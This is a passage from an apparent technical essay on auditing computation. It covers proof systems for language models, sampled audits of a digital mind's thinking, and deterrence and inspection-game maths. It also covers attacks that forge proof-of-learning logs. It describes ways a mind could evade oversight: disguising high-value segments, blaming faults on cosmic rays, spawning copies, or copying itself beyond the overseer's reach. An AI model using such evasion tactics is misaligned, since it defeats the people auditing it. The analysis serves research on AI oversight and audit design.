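Much of the proving work depends on the model's weights and hardly at all on the amount of text, so several requests can share it. Lim and Yong proved three TinyLlama requests together in 116 seconds, compared with 296 seconds for three separate proofs. Combining twelve requests in one proof cut the time per request from 99 seconds to about 15.

The drawback of packing in a sampled audit, as described earlier, is that all twelve requests share one draw. A full proof checks every segment, so packing doesn't weaken it. Sable proves four 4,096-token sequences together in 253 seconds, 2.74 times as long as it takes to prove one.

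The same program produces every second of a mind's year, so different seconds might share proofs in the same way. Much of the saving would disappear if the mind's weights kept changing as it learned.

### What full proofs cost in 2026

Full proofs of language models have become much faster. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds on one machine with 192 processor cores to prove a run of GPT-2 on 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the run itself. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole generated answers, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, another small model. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

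FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, proves runs of the largest model, which has 400 billion parameters. The table converts the figures to tokens per second, but the systems use different machines and their proofs cover different things.

| System | Model size | Tokens proved per second | Hardware | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 124 million | 0.4 | 192-core machine | Sanjaya and colleagues |
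| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | One graphics processor | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve | 124 million | 2.9 | One server | Gailly and colleagues |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | One graphics processor | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 111 | One graphics processor | Solberg |

FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, each FlashProve proof checks one output token, given the text before it, while Sable covers the whole answer.

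Proving a run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself on the same processor, and Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. For a model that uses only a few of its parts for each token, the ratio is 17 to 21. By Song's figures, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial-style service takes to process the same text. The assumption used so far, that proving a model's computation takes 1,000 times as much computing as the computation itself, may therefore be too pessimistic by a factor of 10 or 20. It remains about right for a model that is learning, since Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step.

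Not every system has reached this speed. *NanoZK* measured complete transformer blocks only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width. From those measurements, it projects that a proof of GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes, or two minutes with 12 GPUs.

Sanjaya and colleagues split a proof into parts that share commitments at their boundaries, as neighbouring segments do in a sealed trace. Proving all the parts gives the same guarantee as one large proof, so an overseer could get a full proof by demanding a proof of every segment. On GPT-2, proving in parts was up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT because it kept more processor cores busy. Proving the parts one after another reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

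#### What the price leaves out

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so a mind that proved every second of a year's computation this way would soon expose its weights. FlashProve hides the weights.

Checking a Sable proof takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core, while running the model again takes 1.86 seconds on the graphics processor. An overseer who is allowed to see everything would do better to rerun the computation, but the proof is useful to someone who doesn't have the weights.

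Most of these systems also require the model to use whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour. In Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model, the most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. An early version of Lim and Yong's TinyLlama kept too few digits and produced nonsense, while one that kept more matched about 85% of the time. If a mind had to switch to such arithmetic to make its thoughts provable, it might often think differently, and we couldn't determine from a benchmark whether it was still the same mind.

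A full proof also repeats the computation. Sable goes through the model at least twice, recomputing values that it has no room to store. If the computation were a mind, the moral problem with rerunning it would therefore apply to the whole year, rather than mostly to the sampled seconds, as with a sampled proof.

### How falling prices change the choice

If proving gets 20 times cheaper, sampled and full proofs both benefit. A full proof of the year still requires about 1,200 times as many segment proofs as a sample of 26,240. But the same budget now covers a larger sample. Suppose the overseer can require as much computing for proofs as the mind uses for thinking, and ignore the cost of sealing the trace:

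| Cost of proving a second, relative to thinking it | Share of the year proved | Chance of catching one second | One minute | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.8% | 97% |
| 50 times | 2% | 2% | 70% | Over 99.99% |
| 10 times | 10% | 10% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At Sable's ratio of about 50, a budget that previously caught only hour-long violations would catch most that last a minute, but it would still miss nearly all one-second violations.

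At the $2.50 an hour that Solberg uses, a mind that fitted on one graphics processor would cost about $22,000 a year to run. If proving costs 50 times as much as running, a full proof of that year would cost about $1.1 million, while proving 26,240 random seconds of it would cost about $900. A real mind would probably need far more hardware, which would raise all these costs together.

Designers of new systems still choose sampling. Song uses it partly because of the computation full proofs require, and partly to check the ordinary floating-point arithmetic that commercial services use. The system is designed to catch a provider who cheats on a large share of the work. By default it needs 315 samples, but a provider could corrupt just under half of every response's computation and still pass. Lowering that threshold from half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples. Sampling at that level may be enough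 to detect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but it would be useless for catching an hour of torture in a year.

A sampled proof can still be slow. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to make one for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, almost five times as long as Sable took to prove a full run of a model 50 times larger. Song's prototype took longer partly because its proof hides the model and handles floating-point rounding.

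The estimated gap is much wider for AI training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They expect their sampling scheme to add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that would go toward making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable. The 2 to 10% figure includes preparing for challenges but not proving the sampled steps. Nobody has built the system yet.

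## What an unsampled violation is worth to the violator

Any affordable sample leaves most of the year's trace unchecked, and a mind that knows the sample size can calculate its chances of being caught. An audit that would probably miss a violation can still deter it if the mind expects to lose more than it gains by trying.

### When breaking the rule pays

Let g be what the mind gains from a violation, F the penalty, and P the probability of detection. Gain and penalty are both measured in units of whatever the mind cares about. Suppose the mind is risk-neutral, meaning it compares options by their average outcomes.

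If the overseer takes the gain away from a violator it catches, the mind wins g with probability 1 − P and loses F with probability P. The violation stops paying when

(1 − P)g ≤ PF, which is the same as P ≥ g/(g + F).

If the mind keeps the gain whatever happens, the condition is PF ≥ g.

A sample of 26,240 segments has P = 0.083% against a single bad second in the year-long trace, so the penalty has to be about 1,200 times the gain, whether or not the mind keeps the gain. Against the hour-long violation, P = 95%. A penalty of one nineteenth of the gain is then enough if the mind loses the gain, but the penalty must exceed the gain if the mind keeps it.

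Audits of AI models lead to similar ratios. In Xia and colleagues' example of a 200-step training run with ten steps sampled, the penalty must be 19 times the gain to deter one bad step, but only 1.45 times to deter ten. Lim and Yong also allow for the chance that no audit takes place. On their 70-billion-parameter model, where the sample has a 3/161 chance of finding one bad segment, the penalty must be 53.7 times the gain if the verifier audits every request, and 537 times if it audits one in ten. Hidden retries raise the required penalty further. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* calculates that at a 10% detection probability, five secret attempts raise it from 9 to 99,999 times the gain, because all five samples would have to expose the cheat.

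Whether the mind keeps the gain depends on the violation. A mind that tortures someone for amusement has already enjoyed it by the time the beacon emits a value. A mind that breaks a rule to produce something to sell isn't paid until the sale, which the overseer could delay until the audit is over. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, compare the first case to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest.

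Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market in which strangers run AI models on their own machines and wait, say, seven days for their pay. The penalty for one cheat exposed by an audit is the loss of all outstanding payments, which is about 14,000 payments for a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day. Cheating on a job can't gain more than the job pays, so if audits recognise 90% of cheats, auditing one job in 12,600 is enough. A busier worker has more to lose, so the number of audits per worker stays the same, at about one every three days with a twofold safety margin.

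New workers have no outstanding pay to forfeit, so the market audits nearly all their first jobs and then gradually audits fewer. A newly copied mind would be in the same position, with no savings or wages for an overseer to take.

### Gains that grow with the violation

Suppose each bad second is worth v to the mind, and a violator who is caught loses the gain but pays nothing more. A violation of k seconds escapes with probability of about e^(−ks/N), so its expected value is

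k × v × e^(−ks/N).

Each extra second of violation adds v but increases the risk of losing everything gained so far. The expected gain is highest at k = N/s, which is 1,202 seconds, or 20 minutes. A violation of that length escapes 37% of the time, so it is worth 442 risk-free seconds on average. An hour-long violation escapes only 5% of the time and is worth 180. Doubling the sample would halve both the best length and its expected value.

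If the violator also faces a penalty, the best length for a violation becomes N/s − F/v. A penalty worth 600 bad seconds cuts the violation from 20 minutes to about ten, and one worth 1,202 bad seconds cuts it to zero. So a penalty large enough to deter a one-second violation also deters every longer one.

That stops being true if the mind keeps the gain and the overseer punishes it only once. Under yearly sealing, a mind that spends a day on its violation gains 86,400v and risks a penalty of 1,202v, so once it has broken the rule for a second, it gains more by continuing all day. The overseer can fix this by applying the penalty for every bad segment in the sample. A day-long violation would add about 72 bad segments to the sample, and the expected penalty would match the gain. Sealing more often also helps, since the overseer may catch the mind before it has finished.

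### Gains that one segment delivers

Other violations deliver the whole gain at once. A mind could reset the counter that limits how long it models real people, or use a stolen password, in one second. If the overseer only confiscates the gain, the mind will always try, since it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If the gain is worth $1 million, the overseer needs a penalty of $1.2 billion to deter the violation.

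Some violations bring their reward only at the end. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the example of someone stealing nuclear material in small amounts, where the most valuable theft is the one that completes a bomb. Random sampling works best against such violations, because a mind that needs an hour of forbidden thinking to gain anything faces the full 95% risk for a single reward.

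An overseer can sometimes write rules that turn a short violation into a long one. Moving the count of modelling seconds into the Merkle tree, as described earlier, has this effect.

Lim and Yong point out that the gain from cheating on a language model also depends on the method. Forging one boundary saves little computation, while replacing a long stretch of the run saves a lot but creates many bad segments. A provider trying to cut costs therefore usually has to take a large risk to make a large gain, whereas a mind trying to obtain a password does not.

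### Sampling by value

If some segments are worth more to a violator than others, the overseer can check those more often. Let gᵢ be the most that the mind could gain by violating the rule in segment i. The overseer puts each segment in the sample independently, with probability

pᵢ = gᵢ/(gᵢ + F).

By the first condition, no single violation pays if the mind loses the gain when caught. The mind could still combine several. It escapes only if the sample misses all of them, and each is missed with probability 1 − pᵢ = 1/(1 + gᵢ/F). The combination therefore doesn't pay as long as

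(1 + g₁/F)(1 + g₂/F)(1 + g₃/F)… ≥ 1 + (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …)/F.

This always holds, because multiplying out the left side gives everything on the right plus some positive terms.

Suppose a trace has a million segments:

| Segments | Gain from each | Chance of being sampled | Expected number sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | F/9 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 990,000 | F/9,999 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 |

The overseer expects to open 1,099 segments. Sampling every segment at the rate that the valuable ones require would take 100,000.

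Election auditing is the most similar practice that has been tried. Aslam and colleagues found that checking large precincts more often can cut the number of recounted votes by a factor of two or three, compared with methods based on uniform sampling. They assume that the cheat knows each precinct's chance of selection, and they need a limit on how far the cheat can shift the margin in each precinct. For example, if a cheat would switch at most a fifth of the votes, a precinct with 1,000 votes can shift the margin by up to 400, since each switched vote changes the margin by two.

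An overseer of minds would need similar limits on what a mind could gain from each segment, and a conservative estimate of how much the mind dislikes the penalty. Nobody has a table of what a second of forbidden thought is worth. The computing power used might roughly indicate how many victims a second could hold, but it wouldn't help estimate the value of stolen passwords.

The derivation also assumes that the total gain is the sum of the gains from each second. Suppose one second of forbidden thinking yields the first half of a password and another second yields the second half. Each half alone is worthless, so the formula gives both seconds a sampling probability of zero, although the whole password might be worth as much as F. To deter that theft, the overseer needs a 50% chance of sampling at least one of the two seconds, so it must sample each with a probability of about 29%.

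An imperfect test limits the method further. If the test recognises a bad segment with probability r, the overseer has to divide each sampling probability by r, and the result can't exceed 1. When r is 1%, the overseer can't deter a one-segment violation worth more than F/99, even by opening the whole trace.

#### Estimates that the mind can influence

A mind may be able to disguise a valuable segment as an ordinary one, whereas a precinct's size can't be disguised. In the example above, disguising one segment worth F/9 cuts its chance of selection from one in ten to one in 10,000. The mind can then expect to gain about 0.11F from a violation whose expected gain would otherwise be zero.

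Xia and colleagues measured how much this matters in audits of AI training. The provider reports the change in the model's error and the size of the update to its weights for every step, and the auditor draws extra samples from the steps where these numbers look unusual. In runs of a seven-billion-parameter model, the unusual steps included 9 of the 15 in which the provider had secretly changed the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which it had skipped the update.

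They then timed audits of a smaller model, with samples large enough for a 90% chance of picking a bad step. For two kinds of learning-rate cheating, the guided audit took 49% and 67% less time than uniform sampling. When none of five skipped updates fell in the unusual group, the guided audit took 38% more time. A provider could also smooth the numbers it reports, and the auditor would find out only by replaying those steps.

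Auditing based on suspicion can fail completely. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) notes that no reputation-based system can deter a provider that lowers its risk of detection by cheating more.

The overseer could base its estimates on things the mind doesn't control, such as a power meter, or set a minimum sampling rate for all segments. But to deter a well-disguised violation worth F/9, the minimum rate would have to be one in ten, which would again require a sample of 100,000.

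### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers used to design protocols mainly for two kinds of participant. Semi-honest ones follow the instructions but try to learn more than they should, and malicious ones may do anything. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who cheats if the risk of exposure is low enough. They have in mind companies and politicians who would be badly hurt by the embarrassment of getting caught.

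If a protocol is secure against covert adversaries with deterrence factor ε, the other participants detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. The guarantee doesn't stop a cheater who escapes detection.

In one of their protocols, two people compute something from their private data without showing it to each other. The first sends several encrypted copies of the computation, and the second opens all but one to check that they are correct. With three copies, and a related precaution for the inputs, ε is 1/2, and with ten it is about 0.9. At ε = 1/2, the protocol is only a constant factor slower than one for semi-honest participants.

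For a spot check of a year of a mind's execution, ε would be 0.083%, the figure for the hardest violation to find. The 95% figure for an hour-long violation would be irrelevant. The two-person protocol does better than the overseer's spot check because it opens nearly everything rather than almost nothing.

Cankaya applies the idea to AI treaties. A state that attacks the verification system openly can try as often as it likes, but one that attacks covertly fails if it is exposed once, so the other side can layer several detection methods. But an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the system and use only the attacks that work. A mind can't rehearse against the beacon, but it can practise against the rule's test if it has a copy.

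### Why the overseer should commit to an audit rate

So far the overseer has chosen P and the mind has responded. In practice an overseer may also respond to the mind, for example by inspecting less when violations seem rare. Economists and mathematicians study this interaction as an inspection game. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the use of these games in arms control, accounting and environmental surveillance.

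Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, start from a simple version. An inspection costs the inspector c, and catching a violator brings a reward r. If the inspector always inspected, nobody would violate, and inspecting would be a waste. If the inspector never inspected, everybody would violate. The only stable outcome is for both to randomise so that neither can do better by changing:

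- The inspector is indifferent when the violation rate is c/r.
- The violator, who keeps the gain, is indifferent when the inspection rate is g/F.

Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 unit and catching a violation is worth 20. Then 5% of people violate the rule. If the penalty is ten times what a violator gains, the inspector inspects 10% of the time. If the penalty rises to 100 times the gain, the inspector inspects only 1% of the time, and 5% of people still violate the rule.

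An inspector who can commit to a rate avoids this result. If the inspector makes a binding promise to inspect slightly more than 10% of the time, the violator loses on average from every violation. Michael Maschler introduced this "inspector leadership" in 1966. In his game, the inspector spreads a few inspections over many periods, and the other party sees each one happen and intends a single violation. Von Stengel extends it to several violations, which can bring different rewards.

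The smallest case has two days, one inspection and one intended violation. The penalty for being caught equals the gain from a successful violation, and the inspector loses half as much from a violation it catches as from one that succeeds. The inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/3, and otherwise on the second. Without commitment, the other party violates on the first day with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3 of the loss from a successful violation. If the inspector commits to the plan, the other party waits through the first day and violates on the second only if the inspection has already been used. This halves the expected loss to 1/3.

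Sealing the trace before drawing the sample removes that last third. The mind has to finish both days before it learns which one the overseer will open, so it can no longer wait until the inspection is over to commit a violation. If the overseer picks each day with equal probability, a penalty equal to the gain is enough to deter it.

Daily or hourly sealing could bring the problem back if the overseer had a fixed number of openings for the year. Once the overseer had used them up, perhaps in November, the mind would face no audits until January. Selecting each segment independently of earlier draws avoids this.

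The agreed formula and the beacon let the overseer commit to an audit rule. In Lin and Zhang's market, anyone can recompute which jobs the rule selected, so the operator can't secretly audit less. The commitment must also be believable, because a mind that expects the overseer to ignore the list of selected jobs will behave as if there were no list.

### Penalties with a ceiling

Raising the penalty can substitute for checking more segments only up to a point, because every penalty has a maximum. Lin and Zhang's workers can lose only their deposit and unpaid earnings, after which they can return under another name. A mind could lose its money, computing time, freedom or existence. Even under threat of deletion, a one-second violation is worthwhile to a mind that values the gain at more than about 1/1,200 of its own survival.

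When the overseer can't raise the penalty, it has to check more often, and its budget may not allow that either. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models an inspector with limited capacity. If the inspector's highest possible audit rate is too low to deter firms, every self-interested firm violates the rule.

Some minds also have much less to lose than others. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that a uniform audit first deters those who lose most when caught, and that deterring everyone is worthwhile only as audits become free. A mind that expects to be switched off next week would be among the last to be deterred. So would a copy that another mind created to commit the violation and hand over the proceeds. In that case, the overseer would have to punish the mind that profits, which may be hard to identify.

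A penalty of 1,200 times the gain may also be unjust. On average it takes back what violators gain, but only by ruining about one violator in 1,200 and letting the others go. For a digital mind, severe punishment could be the kind of harm the rule exists to prevent. If a mind runs at a thousand times human speed, a year of confinement on the machine's clock would last a thousand years on Bostrom and Shulman's view of subjective time.

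*Audit Games* (2013), which builds on Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime, treats punishment as something the auditor chooses along with inspections. That approach seems right for minds too. An overseer who first sets a humane limit on F and then calculates how much to sample will often be unable to deter very short violations.

The formulas may also overstate how much a large penalty deters. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* cites evidence that the certainty of detection matters as well. If minds respond to certainty as people do, a huge penalty with a one in 1,200 chance of detection would deter less than a modest penalty with a one in two chance.

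### Harm that comes before the verdict

The conditions compare the penalty with the violator's gain, not the victim's loss. This can help the overseer, because a small penalty should stop a mind that gains only mild amusement from an hour of torture.

But a mind that doesn't care about punishment has an F of zero, so no amount of sampling can deter it if it keeps the gain. A mind may also create a suffering person by accident, as Arbital describes, though the threat of a penalty might make it more careful. For both kinds of mind, the audit is mainly a way to stop the next violation, and it does nothing for a victim who has already suffered.

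The worst case is a violation that lets the mind escape the overseer's reach, for example by letting it copy itself to a machine the overseer doesn't control. Lin and Zhang list among their preconditions that verdicts arrive before the payments go out and that somebody enforces the forfeit, but a mind that has escaped can ignore the verdict. To prevent such a violation, the overseer needs barriers that work before the act, such as holding back all outgoing data until the check is complete.

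### False alarms and excuses

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honest minds too. Deterrence depends on how much a violation adds to a mind's risk of punishment, which *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) calls the detection gap. At one false alarm per 100,000 segments, a sample of 26,240 segments flags an honest mind 23% of the time. A one-second violation raises that by only 0.064 percentage points, so the penalty has to be about 1,560 times the gain, up from 1,200 times without false alarms.

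An honest mind then expects to lose about 360 times what it would have gained from a one-second violation. Because the penalty must rise as the sample shrinks, a smaller sample reduces this expected loss only slightly, and never below about 315 times the gain.

Lin and Zhang prove a general version of this. Suppose honest workers will tolerate losing 1% of their income to false alarms, cheating on a job can gain as much as the job pays, and the judge recognises 90% of cheats. An audit rate can then deter cheating without driving away honest workers only if the judge wrongly flags no more than 0.9% of honest jobs. At 0.1%, a wide range of audit rates works, but at 1% none does. Longer payment delays and larger penalties make no difference, because they hurt honest workers and cheats in the same proportion. *TAO* requires the reward for honest work to cover both the work and the expected cost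 of wrongful penalties. An honest worker can leave if it doesn't, but a mind under compulsory audit may not be able to.

The overseer also has to decide what a failed check is evidence of. Suppose one mind in 100 commits an hour-long violation. Out of 10,000 minds, the audit flags about 95 of the 100 violators and about 2,280 of the 9,900 honest minds. Only one flagged mind in 25 is guilty, so a flag alone would not justify punishment.

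Rerunning the segment on another machine will expose many faults in the checking equipment, but if the record really is wrong, rerunning won't show why. For the mind whose counter stands at 3,000 modelling seconds, a cosmic ray that flipped the binary digit representing 2,048 would set the counter to 952. A mind that wanted more modelling time could make the same change and blame a cosmic ray. If the overseer accepts this excuse from half of all real violators, it has to double the penalty to keep the same deterrent.

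Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false positives are typical, and agreeing on a procedure in which the audited party discloses more and more until the parties can tell whether the failure came from error or malice. For a mind, each disclosure exposes more of its private thought. The overseer could also require minds to use memory that detects flipped bits, and to report any fault before the beacon emits its value. An honest mind loses little by reporting early, while a violator who did so would draw attention to a segment that the sample would probably have missed.

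### Overseers who grow lax

If audits succeed in deterring violations, they will find none. After ten years of clean audits, a regulator may decide that checking 26,240 segments a year is a waste of money.

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate how this could go wrong when inspectors and citizens copy whichever of their peers are doing better. High penalties usually eliminate crime permanently, as do light ones only slightly larger than the gain from crime, while medium penalties are the most dangerous. But when inspectors are very rare and crime starts below the rate at which inspecting is worthwhile, the inspectors give up before crime dies out, and eventually everyone is a criminal. A single overseer with legal duties wouldn't copy peers in this way, but would still be tempted to stop checking when violations are rare.

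The beacon determines which segments the overseer should check, but it doesn't ensure that the overseer checks them properly. A lazy checker can report "pass" every time and will almost always be right if most minds are honest. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI training, addresses it with a "capture-the-flag" protocol that gives checkers a reason to work even when nobody cheats.

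In an audit of a mind, a third party could plant errors in the opened segments and see whether the checker reports them. With 20 planted errors, a checker who examined half of the segments would find them all about once in a million audits, and one who examined 90% would find them all 12% of the time. The mind shouldn't plant the errors, since it could list a real violation as a planted one.

Planting violations works well for a rule such as "run the registered program", where a corrupted end state harms nobody. It is harder for a ban on simulated suffering, because the third party can't plant a real victim. A harmless imitation that triggers the test would show that the checker ran the test, but not that the test detects suffering.

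## Proof-of-learning, the spot check of model training

Of the computations that people have audited by spot checks, training an AI model is the most similar to a mind's year of thinking. It is a long computation in which each step starts from the state the previous step left. Proof-of-learning, an early scheme for auditing training, appeared in 2021, and by 2022 researchers had shown how to defeat it. Later schemes have fixed most of its faults, but none has been tried on a mind.

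### What the scheme was meant to prove

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses two disputes. In the first, someone steals a trained model and claims to have made it, and the real owner wants to show who trained it. In the second, a company spreads a training job over strangers' computers and wants to check that each one did its share.

In both cases the evidence is a log of the training run. An honest trainer can produce the log with little extra work by saving data during training. The scheme works if forging a log takes at least as much computing as training the model, because having the finished model then doesn't save a thief any computing. A valid log would show that the trainer did the work and followed the stated procedure, but not that the model is any good or that the training data were harmless.

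Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, works out how the model's error would change if each weight changed (the gradient, g), and moves the weights W a little in the direction that reduces the error:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η gₜ,

where η is the learning rate. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

The trainer saves the weights every k steps in a log, which also records which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a time stamp. This prevents a thief from copying the log and claiming to have been first.

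To check the log, the verifier does the following:

1. It checks the starting weights, which must either look like a random draw from a standard distribution or come with a proof-of-learning of their own. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim a lucky start.
2. For each epoch, it measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring saves and ranks these updates by size.
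3. It replays the Q largest updates, starting from the saved weights and using the same batches.
4. It accepts an update if the replayed weights end within a distance δ of the recorded ones.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who does less than the full training will probably leave a large jump between two checkpoints. Checking only the largest updates also saves the verifier work. If an epoch has 390 steps and the trainer saves a checkpoint every ten, a verifier who checks the five largest updates (Q = 5) replays 50 steps, or 13% of the epoch.

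### How far an honest replay drifts

The tests used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 50,000 small training pictures, sorted into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Each model trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps.

Jia and colleagues measured how closely an honest verifier could reproduce an honest run, using a scale where 1 is the distance between two models that different people trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run gave an error of 0.955, even with the same starting weights and batches, so the verifier's final model was practically unrelated to the original. Small differences from the hardware and its software had accumulated over 78,000 steps.

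Switching the software to its deterministic mode cut the whole-run error to 0.569 for ResNet-20 but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It didn't help ResNet-50. The verifier therefore had to replay short stretches and choose a δ above the honest error but well below 1. Saving once per epoch, as many trainers do anyway, kept the error low enough.

The starting check worked well. A standard statistical test could tell the weights from random ones after an average of seven steps for ResNet-20 and one step for ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues argued that reconstructing a run backwards from its final weights takes at least as much computing as training. The other forgeries they considered also took at least as much, but they had no proof that this was true of every possible forgery.

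### How it failed

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found attacks that take less computation than earlier ones. The team, which included everyone who had worked on the original proof-of-learning paper, showed that two assumptions behind the verifier's check were false.

The selection rule assumes that if the chosen updates are valid, so are the rest. But the rule was public and the forger wrote the log, so the forger could decide which updates the verifier would choose. With Q = 5, the forged logs contained five valid updates in each epoch and were otherwise invalid, and the verifier picked those five every time. A verifier who secretly used a larger Q would catch such forgeries, but only until forgers learned the new number.

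Using a single tolerance δ for every update is based on the assumption that honest errors have the same limit throughout training. Fang and colleagues tested this with the strongest possible verifier, one who replays every update in the log. Invalid logs still passed on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and making them took almost no computation. A larger sample can't fix this, because the verifier had already checked every update. A smaller δ can't fix it either, because the verifier would start to reject honest trainers.

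In tests, a tolerance that depends on the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time. Proving that it would also stop new attacks would have required a precise account of how hardware errors affect training, which nobody had.

#### A correction to an earlier attack

Zhang and others had already claimed that proof-of-learning was broken. Fang and colleagues agree, but they dispute the demonstration. One of Zhang's attacks did not work for either team. Another worked only with lenient settings, such as 100 steps between saves and a tolerance that let the model differ by 10%. Zhang and others had assumed that the attacker could choose these settings, but the verifier chooses them. When Fang and colleagues made both settings about ten times stricter, the attack failed on CIFAR-100.

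The correction matters because, after Zhang's result alone, a verifier could have kept the scheme and tightened its settings. The attacks by Fang and colleagues worked without any control over the settings, so the rules themselves had to change.

#### A question that is still open

Fang and colleagues also asked whether a thief who knows the final weights could find a fully valid log that leads to them, using less computation than honest training. They found no practical way. When they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random choices, the final weights lay about 71 units apart, which is more than their own length of 55. Reaching one particular model by a second route therefore looks very hard, but proving this would require solving open problems in learning theory.

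### Drawing the sample at random

The obvious remedy for a predictable selection rule is to choose iterations at random after the trainer has committed to the log. VeriML, a system from the same year as proof-of-learning, worked this way. According to Xia and colleagues, the trainer commits to every iteration and then supplies cryptographic proofs for a random selection of them.

*SciCheck* gives the best measurements of what a random draw achieves. Its experiments covered small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and the verifier opened ten segments of 50 steps from each run. In one attack, the scientist trained for part of the run and made up the rest. The table compares the share of fake runs that passed with the limit from the usual sampling formula:

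| Share of the run that was fake | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% came from one type of model, for which 22 of 45 fake runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten segments the verifier opened fell in the fake part. In the other, the verifier opened a partly fake segment, but the scientist had honestly computed its first 35 steps, and the tolerance was loose enough for the rest to pass.

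The verifier in *SciCheck* also had a statistical judge, which looked for oddities in the reported gradients. It was good at spotting some other kinds of cheating, but it could barely detect a scientist who filled the gap with copied statistics. Given one fake run and one honest run, the judge and two standard detectors ranked the fake one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

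The verifier also had to train its own model to build the judge, so checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as repeating it. Replaying the ten segments took less than a second and a half and, overall, caught as much cheating without the judge as with it. Unlike Fang's, the forgers in these tests didn't try to build logs that would survive a replay, so the results are little evidence about the tolerance.

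#### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues aim to make honest training the most profitable choice, rather than to catch every cheat. The trainer divides the run into T stages and posts a hash of the weights after each one. The verifier then uses its own secret randomness to pick α stages and replays them.

Suppose training costs M in total and a trainer who passes receives a reward R. A trainer who skips one stage saves M/T but loses the reward with probability α/T. Since R is larger than M, the expected loss exceeds the saving even if the verifier checks only one stage. The verifier needs more checks if a false stage can sometimes pass, or if trainers race for the reward, because a cheat then finishes sooner and is more likely to win.

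Zhao and colleagues prove that a number of checks proportional to log T is enough. If the reward is twice the cost of training, a false stage always fails when checked, and competition isn't too fierce, their condition is met by checking 16 stages out of 1,000 or 20 out of 10,000. For a run of E epochs, checking therefore adds computation on the order of (log E)/E of the training itself, a fraction that shrinks as runs get longer. In proof-of-learning, the verifier replays Q updates in every epoch, so the fraction stays the same. If the trainer also puts down a deposit comparable to the reward, the number of checks doesn't have to grow with T.

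To give the verifiers a reason to keep working, the trainer runs some stages (a fifth of them in the experiments) with one of two alternative random seeds, and verifiers earn money for reporting which one the trainer used. These stages are still valid training, so the alternative seeds don't harm the model.

The theorem covers only trainers who want to make money. A saboteur may not care about the reward, and one who plants a backdoor in a single stage out of 1,000 escapes ten checks 99% of the time. In the experiments, too, a trainer who cheated on only some stages sometimes passed, while five attacks that made every stage false never succeeded.

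### Comparing the replay with the record

Random selection does not fix the second failure, the tolerance. Zhao and colleagues propose to remove the tolerance by fixing the random seed, so that the trainer and the verifier use the same batches and get the same result. This solves less of the problem than it seems to, because the log in proof-of-learning already fixed the batches, and the remaining errors came from the hardware and its software. Zhao and colleagues concede in a footnote that machines may round differently, and suggest using high precision with a tolerance too small to help an attacker.

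The seed does prevent another kind of fraud, in which a trainer submits an old or stolen model. The seed depends on a recently published value and on the trainer's identity, so such a model will have been trained with the wrong one.

#### A better yardstick

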